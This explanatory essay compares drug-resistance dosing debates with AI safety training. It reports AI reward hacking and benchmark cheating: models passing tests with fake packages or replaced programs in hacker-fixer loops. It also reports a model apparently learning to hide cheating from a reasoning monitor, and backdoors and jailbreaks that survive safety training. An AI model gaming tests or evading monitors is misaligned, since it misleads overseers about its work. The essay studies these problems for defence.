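A game can also describe a single conversation. In *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, Han and Zhu (2025) treat each refusal as a move, and the attacker responds with a new prompt. They call safety "fragile" if the model blocks a prompt but many nearby variations still work. They aim for a state in which such variations rarely work, though an unrelated jailbreak still might.

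Behaviours in training adapt without planning, so modelling them requires a different kind of game. Stein and colleagues combine a rational leader, who can anticipate how a population will evolve, with followers that can only adapt to what the leader has already done. A developer fits the role of leader fairly well, and a set of reward hacks fits the role of followers. A model that could predict how its developers will score it, and change its behaviour in advance, would fit the follower role less well.

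### The argument from immunity

An analogy with the immune system leads to a stronger claim, that suppression makes AI misbehaviour more dangerous. The immune system protects the body by recognising pathogens and responding to them, and people become more vulnerable when drugs suppress that response. On this argument, safety training stops a model from expressing harmful patterns but leaves them in place, disconnected from anything that could correct them. The argument implies that developers should show models examples of harmful reasoning and explain what is wrong with it.

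There is good evidence that abilities and behaviours can survive the training meant to suppress them. Nikolić and colleagues found that the best jailbreaks recover nearly all of a model's original accuracy, so training a model to refuse can leave its abilities largely intact. *From Models to Services* also notes that backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger activates, can survive standard safety training. However, researchers had deliberately trained those backdoors into the models, and their survival does not show that safety training made them more dangerous.

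Immunosuppressant drugs are a poor analogy for safety training because they weaken the body's defences, whereas safety training weakens the misbehaviour. Safety training is closer to an antibiotic, and the counterpart of immunosuppression would be removing a model's refusals.

Forest fires are a better example of harmful suppression, because putting out every small fire lets fuel build up for a larger one. But a model whose weights stay fixed after release does not accumulate misbehaviour between conversations. Further training can increase misbehaviour, as in a small training run described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* report, where pressure on the model's written reasoning probably led to more silent hacks. That result is a reason to check what each measure does, but it doesn't show that suppression is generally harmful. A more defensible argument is that suppression can hide misbehaviour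 from ordinary tests, so developers trust a model more than they should.

The proposed remedy is more convincing than the diagnosis. The method from He and colleagues, which trains a model to recover from a half-finished cheating answer, reduced cheating more than ordinary fine-tuning did. But ordinary fine-tuning also removed most of the cheating, so it was far from harmful.

Exposure is not always the best protection. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that filtering harmful topics out of pretraining data can prevent misuse of open-weight models more robustly. A jailbreak cannot recover dangerous knowledge that a model never acquired. Filtering is less suited to general skills such as planning or understanding deception, which also have harmless uses.

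If the argument is right, jailbreaks should work less well on models that learn to recognise harmful reasoning than on models that learn only to refuse. This result would favour the proposed training, but it would not show that refusal training does harm. Researchers would need to find a context in which refusal-trained models misbehave more than copies without safety training to show that. Dubiński and colleagues made a similar comparison for inoculation prompting, and the treated models mostly misbehaved less than the untreated ones.

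## Is it ever safer to suppress a failure less?

If removing one AI failure lets a worse one spread, a developer might do better to leave the first partly in place. Doctors face a similar choice about drug doses, and researchers disagree about whether killing susceptible pathogens as fast as possible slows resistance or speeds it up.

### The argument over drug doses

The traditional advice is to treat an infection with a high dose. This leaves fewer pathogens alive to mutate and become resistant, and it can kill partly resistant pathogens before they acquire the further mutations that would make them fully resistant. Even critics of high doses accept that aggressive treatment is probably wise for HIV, which mutates so fast that new resistant mutants are a major threat to the patient.

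Those critics include Read, Day and Huijben (2011), in *The Evolution of Drug Resistance and the Curious Orthodoxy of Aggressive Chemotherapy*. They agree that high doses reduce the number of new mutants, but point out that these doses also give any resistant pathogens already present the greatest possible advantage. Most people with malaria carry several strains, which compete inside the body. If a resistant strain makes up half of an infection and fully replaces the strains that treatment kills, its numbers double. If it makes up less than 1%, treatment could increase its transmission more than a hundredfold.

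Resistant parasites may also exist before anyone uses the drug. A malaria patient has about 10<sup>12</sup> parasites when treatment starts, and there are at least 250 million symptomatic cases a year. Read and colleagues think it plausible that, for almost any drug yet to be invented, at least one of these parasites is already resistant. Aggressive treatment can't prevent a mutation that has already happened. They recommend imposing no more selection for resistance than a patient's health requires, and suggest testing such rules as stopping the drug once the patient feels better.

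### When high or low doses work best

Day and Read (2016), in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, put both sides of the argument into one formula. The probability that resistance emerges in a patient is approximately

$$P = 1-e^{-(D+S)}, \qquad D=\int_0^a \lambda\,\pi\,dt, \qquad S=-n\ln(1-\pi_0).$$

Here $D$ is the risk from resistant microbes that arise during a treatment of length $a$. It depends on the rate $\lambda$ at which they appear and the probability $\pi$ that one of them multiplies instead of dying out. $S$ is the risk from $n$ resistant microbes present at the start, each of which has probability $\pi_0$ of multiplying. A higher dose usually lowers $\lambda$ but raises $\pi$ by removing competitors.

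Suppose a low dose allows two resistant mutants to arise on average, each with a 5% chance of multiplying. A high dose allows only 0.1 mutants on average, but raises each one's chance of multiplying to 50%. The table gives the probability that resistance emerges in these two cases, and in a third where the high dose is strong enough to suppress the resistant strain too, cutting that chance to 1%.

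| Situation | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| No resistant microbes at the start | 10% | 5% |
| Three resistant microbes at the start | 22% | 88% |
| Three at the start, high dose also suppresses them | 22% | 3% |

Each side is therefore right in some circumstances. High doses work best if a safe dose can suppress the resistant strain. According to Day and Read, modern combination therapy for HIV can stop the virus from multiplying when patients take it as prescribed. If no safe dose can suppress the resistant strain, a high dose may still be better when there are no resistant microbes at the start, but only if the benefit of preventing mutations outweighs the loss of competition from drug-sensitive microbes. In Day and Read's simulations, which began without resistant microbes, changing only how well the resistant strain withstood the drug switched the better dose from high to low.

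The two sides also define the emergence of resistance differently. Ankomah and Levin, whose model favoured high doses, counted resistance as emerging once a single resistant microbe appeared. Day and Read counted it only when resistant microbes became numerous enough to cause symptoms or spread to others. In Day and Read's example favouring low doses, high doses led to fewer outbreaks if every appearance of a mutant counts as one, but the outbreaks that did occur were much larger.

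The risk of resistance usually peaks at an intermediate dose, so Day and Read recommend either the lowest effective dose or the highest tolerable one. Low doses are risky in practice, because a patient who absorbs more of the drug than expected could end up near the peak. Their rule also has exceptions. Kuosmanen, Cairns and colleagues found that an intermediate dose gave the best chance of a cure in a model where the drug itself makes mutations more frequent (*Drug-induced resistance evolution necessitates less aggressive treatment*, 2021).

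### Malaria experiments in mice

The direct evidence comes from mice, because researchers can't deliberately infect people with competing malaria strains and withhold treatment. In *Competitive release of drug resistance following drug treatment*, de Roode, Culleton and colleagues (2004) infected mice with a susceptible and a resistant strain of a rodent malaria parasite, then let mosquitoes feed on them. In untreated mice, the susceptible strain suppressed the resistant one and reduced its transmission. When the mice were treated with the drug, the resistant strain spread to mosquitoes as well as it would have alone.

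In *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens*, Huijben, Bell and colleagues (2013) varied how much drug they gave infected mice. In their first experiment, each mouse received about 10 resistant parasites and a million susceptible ones. In the second, they added about 25 resistant parasites when the susceptible population was near its peak, to imitate a new mutation. Light treatment was a single dose of 4 mg/kg, moderate was a single dose of 8 mg/kg, and aggressive was 8 mg/kg a day for five or seven days. The analysis included five to ten mice per group.

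Resistant parasites barely grew in untreated mice, and the more drug the mice received, the more these parasites multiplied. The estimated probability that the resistant parasites would infect a mosquito was negligible after light treatment and 162 times as high after aggressive treatment. Lightly treated mice were at least as healthy as aggressively treated mice, and both were healthier than untreated mice.

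These experiments had a proper untreated control and are strong evidence for competitive release. They are weaker evidence against high doses in general, because the researchers put resistant parasites into every mouse. That removed the main advantage of a high dose, which is to prevent resistance from arising. Huijben and colleagues decline to make clinical recommendations from one drug and one animal model.

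### Adaptive cancer therapy

Cancer doctors have tested adaptive therapy in people. It pauses treatment while many drug-sensitive cells are still alive, so that these cells can compete with the resistant ones. This relies on resistant cells being less fit than sensitive ones without the drug. If they are, the sensitive cells should regrow faster during the pause, and the drug should work again when treatment resumes.

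*Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot trial in men with advanced prostate cancer. The researchers stopped the drug abiraterone when a patient's PSA, a blood protein used to track the cancer, had fallen by more than half, and restarted it when PSA returned to its original level.

| | Adaptive (17 men) | Continuous (16 men) |
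|---|---|---|
| Median time until the cancer progressed | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |

The men on adaptive therapy spent 46% of their time in the trial off the drug. However, the researchers chose the comparison group from the records of men who met the entry requirements but had opted for standard treatment, rather than assigning men to the two groups at random. *Response to Mistry*, the researchers' reply to a critic, says the groups were well matched on several measures but acknowledges this limitation. ANZUP's *ANZadapt*, a randomised trial with a target of 84 patients in Australia and New Zealand, is in follow-up and should provide stronger evidence.

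An earlier randomised trial found that intermittent hormone treatment was no better than continuous treatment. Zhang and colleagues argue that the trial's first eight months of treatment killed nearly all the sensitive cells, leaving too few to hold back the resistant ones. Their simulations support this explanation, but the trial did not test it.

Adaptive therapy can also do harm. *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell lung cancer* (Pressley, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that mice with human lung tumours survived for an average of 221 days on continuous treatment, 127 on adaptive treatment and 52 without treatment, with five mice in each group. The untreated tumours grew at a nearly constant proportional rate instead of slowing as they got larger, so there was no sign that cells were competing for space or nutrients. If sensitive cells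 don't hold back resistant ones, leaving them alive only adds to the tumour. The researchers' models also suggested that tumours gained resistance during treatment faster than they lost it during pauses.

### Combining and alternating drugs

Another way to manage resistance is to make it rarer by using two drugs together. If one parasite in 10<sup>12</sup> resists the first drug, and resistance to the second is equally rare and independent, only one in 10<sup>24</sup> resists both. With 250 million malaria patients a year and 10<sup>12</sup> parasites in each, about 250 million parasites a year would resist the first drug, but one that resisted both would arise only about once every 4,000 years. This benefit mostly disappears if one mutation protects against both drugs, or if resistance to one of them is already common.

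Doctors can also alternate drugs or give different drugs in different places. Huijben, Boampong and colleagues (2026) note in *Lessons from oncology* that little field evidence shows which approach works best. A study of seven intensive care units in five European countries found no difference in resistance between rotating antibiotics over time and using several at once across patients. A three-year study of mosquito control in Mexico did not show that either approach was much better than using a single insecticide. In cancer, drug mixtures have typically given only limited benefits over single drugs.

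Alternating drugs may work better when resistance to one makes a pathogen more vulnerable to another, which is called collateral sensitivity. *Optimization of sequential therapies to maximize extinction of resistant bacteria* (Molina-Hernández, Cuesta and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with two antibiotics that each halved the reproduction rate of susceptible bacteria. Bacteria resistant to only one drug reproduced at the normal rate under that drug but at 2.5% of the normal rate under the other.

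Switching drugs could then eradicate the whole population, even though neither drug could do so alone. Switching too fast failed because bacteria resistant to the first drug had to become dominant before the population was vulnerable to the second. But waiting too long gave bacteria more time to become resistant to both drugs. In one case, adding a single doubly resistant cell to a population of about 100 reduced the chance of eradication at the next switch from 55% to 26%. The strategy also needed strong collateral sensitivity in both directions, meaning that resistance to either drug had to make bacteria much more sensitive to the other. These results come from a model, not from patients.

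### When leaving an AI failure in place could help

The argument for low doses applies to AI only if a known failure A holds back a failure B that is worse. Suppose that fixing A prevents $\Delta_A$ failures of that kind and causes $\Delta_B$ extra failures of the other. If each failure does harm $h_A$ or $h_B$, leaving A alone is better than fixing it only when

$$h_B\,\Delta_B > h_A\,\Delta_A.$$

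In the first section's example of 1,000 prompts, displacement raised B's failures from 10 to 40, while A's fell from 90 to 9. The fix prevented 81 A failures and caused 30 B failures, so each B failure would have to be more than 2.7 times as harmful as an A failure to justify leaving A alone. If B persisted without increasing, $\Delta_B$ would be zero and there would be no reason to leave A alone, however harmful B was.

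Clarke and colleagues' digit classifier shows how hard this condition can be to meet. Adding clean images stopped it from misreading most of the digits 0 to 4, but made it misread many more of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 when they had a white patch. Assuming all digits are equally common and important, the original classifier would make fewer errors only if more than about two thirds of images had the patch. Removing the false labels would be better than either option.

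To justify leaving A in place, a developer would need to compare at least four sets of copies of the same model: one without a fix, one with A partly suppressed, one with A fully suppressed, and one with both A and B suppressed. Each set would need several training runs, and the developer would have to measure how often both failures occur and how much harm they do. Suppressing A only partly would make sense if it led to less total harm than suppressing A fully and the developer had no acceptable way to suppress both failures. The lack of an acceptable way to suppress both is like having a strain that no safe dose can control, and it might arise in AI if a defence also made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

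None of the AI experiments described so far makes all these comparisons, and some results count against suppressing failures less. In Alavi's theory of shortcuts, covering an additional shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst group. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a weak penalty on cheating had almost no effect, while a strong one nearly eliminated cheating.

Copying adaptive therapy would be harder still, because A would have to become more common again at B's expense whenever the developer paused the fix. If A and B are reward hacks that earn equal reward, A has no advantage that would make this happen. But developers can test holding back treatment more easily than doctors can, because they can give identical copies of a model different treatments and go back to an earlier version if one goes wrong.

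### Penalties that hide a failure

Another reason to suppress a failure less applies even when no second failure would take its place. A penalty on the visible signs of a failure may teach a model to hide them, as probably happened in the training run described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* report. The developer then finds the failure harder to detect.

Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 attempts and a monitor that reads its reasoning catches 90 of them. After a penalty on suspicious reasoning, the model cheats in 80 attempts, but the monitor catches only 20, so undetected cheating rises from 10 attempts to 60. If the developer uses the monitor to block cheating before it does harm, the penalty lets six times as many cases through. The penalty helps if nobody acts on the monitor's warnings, because total cheating has fallen from 100 attempts to 80.

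This is a reason to leave certain evidence alone while still suppressing the failure. A developer can penalise the cheating itself, repair the tests that reward it, or remove the bad training data. Penalising cheating requires a detector, which the model may also learn to evade during training. A second detector not used in training can reveal this evasion, as it did in one of Jiang and colleagues' runs.

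Inoculation prompting also permits bad behaviour during training, but it is not meant to keep a rival failure in check or preserve a means of detection.

### Combined defences and the hacker-fixer loop

Using several defences at once seems more promising for AI than leaving failures in place. If two independent checks each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both. As with drugs, the gain is smaller if the same trick defeats both checks. Alternating defences seems less promising, since an old jailbreak would work again whenever the defence against it was switched off. Collateral sensitivity could still help a developer choose which defences to combine. For example, putting a request into code may get it past a word filter but make it easier for a detector of unusual text to catch.

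The nearest counterpart to combination treatment is a method for repairing the automatic tests that score AI agents. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) first asked three leading models to cheat on 1,968 tasks from five collections. The models succeeded on 323 of them, or 16%, without seeing the code that checked the answers. Many tasks had several weaknesses, so a repair that blocked only one would leave the others. For example, one task asked the agent to set up a virtual display, and agents could pass by installing fake packages, running a fake process or replacing the program that reported the screen sizes.

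The loop uses three AI agents. A hacker tries to pass the test without doing the task, a fixer changes the test to block the method that worked, and a solver checks that an honest solution still passes. If it doesn't, the loop discards the repair and the fixer tries again. Otherwise, the hacker attacks the repaired test. This continues until the hacker fails three times in a row or the loop reaches its limit, usually ten rounds.

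Two additions broaden the search. The hacker can read the checking code, which helps it find weaknesses that a stronger model might find without reading it. Fixers working on different tasks also share general repairs, so a defence discovered on one task can protect others that use the same checking code.

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, and tested the repairs against two stronger ones. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on a task from KernelBench, which scores models on writing fast code for graphics processors.

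| Version of the loop | Gemini 3.1 Pro, given known exploits | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | Claude Opus 4.7, no hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 62% | 76% | 61% |
| Neither addition | 52% | 20% | 61% |
| Shared repairs only | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| Access to checking code only | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Both additions | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without either addition, the hacker gave up after two rounds, but Claude Opus 4.7 still succeeded as often as before. So a loop's failure to find more exploits is poor evidence that none remain. Sharing also mattered in the full version, where the final test for this task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from the task itself.

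The gains were smaller on Terminal Bench, a more varied set of command-line tasks. Across 77 tasks, repairing the tests reduced the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks from 39% to 17% without hints, and from 50% to 39% when the researchers told the model about known exploits. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%.

This problem was more serious on KernelBench. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with a single reference solution, which didn't use a common method of loading custom code. The fixers blocked that method, and the final test rejected every honest solution from both of the stronger models. Relaxing two of the checks restored the pass rates to 98% and 92% without letting any attacks through.

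These results show that broad, repeated repair can suppress many exploits at once, but they give little evidence about displacement. On KernelBench, the researchers collected one set of attacks and scored it against every version of the test, so the attackers had no chance to switch methods. On Terminal Bench, all eight known exploits became less successful, though each drop on its own could be due to chance. The researchers did not count how often the attackers chose each exploit when they had no hints.

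The attackers had also been told to cheat. To learn how repairs affect a model that discovers cheating during training, a researcher could train some copies on the original tests, some on tests with one exploit blocked and some on fully repaired tests, then count how often each exploit appears. A few tasks would remain open to cheating even in the fully repaired tests. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but this looks the same as an ordinary deletion inside the test's isolated environment.
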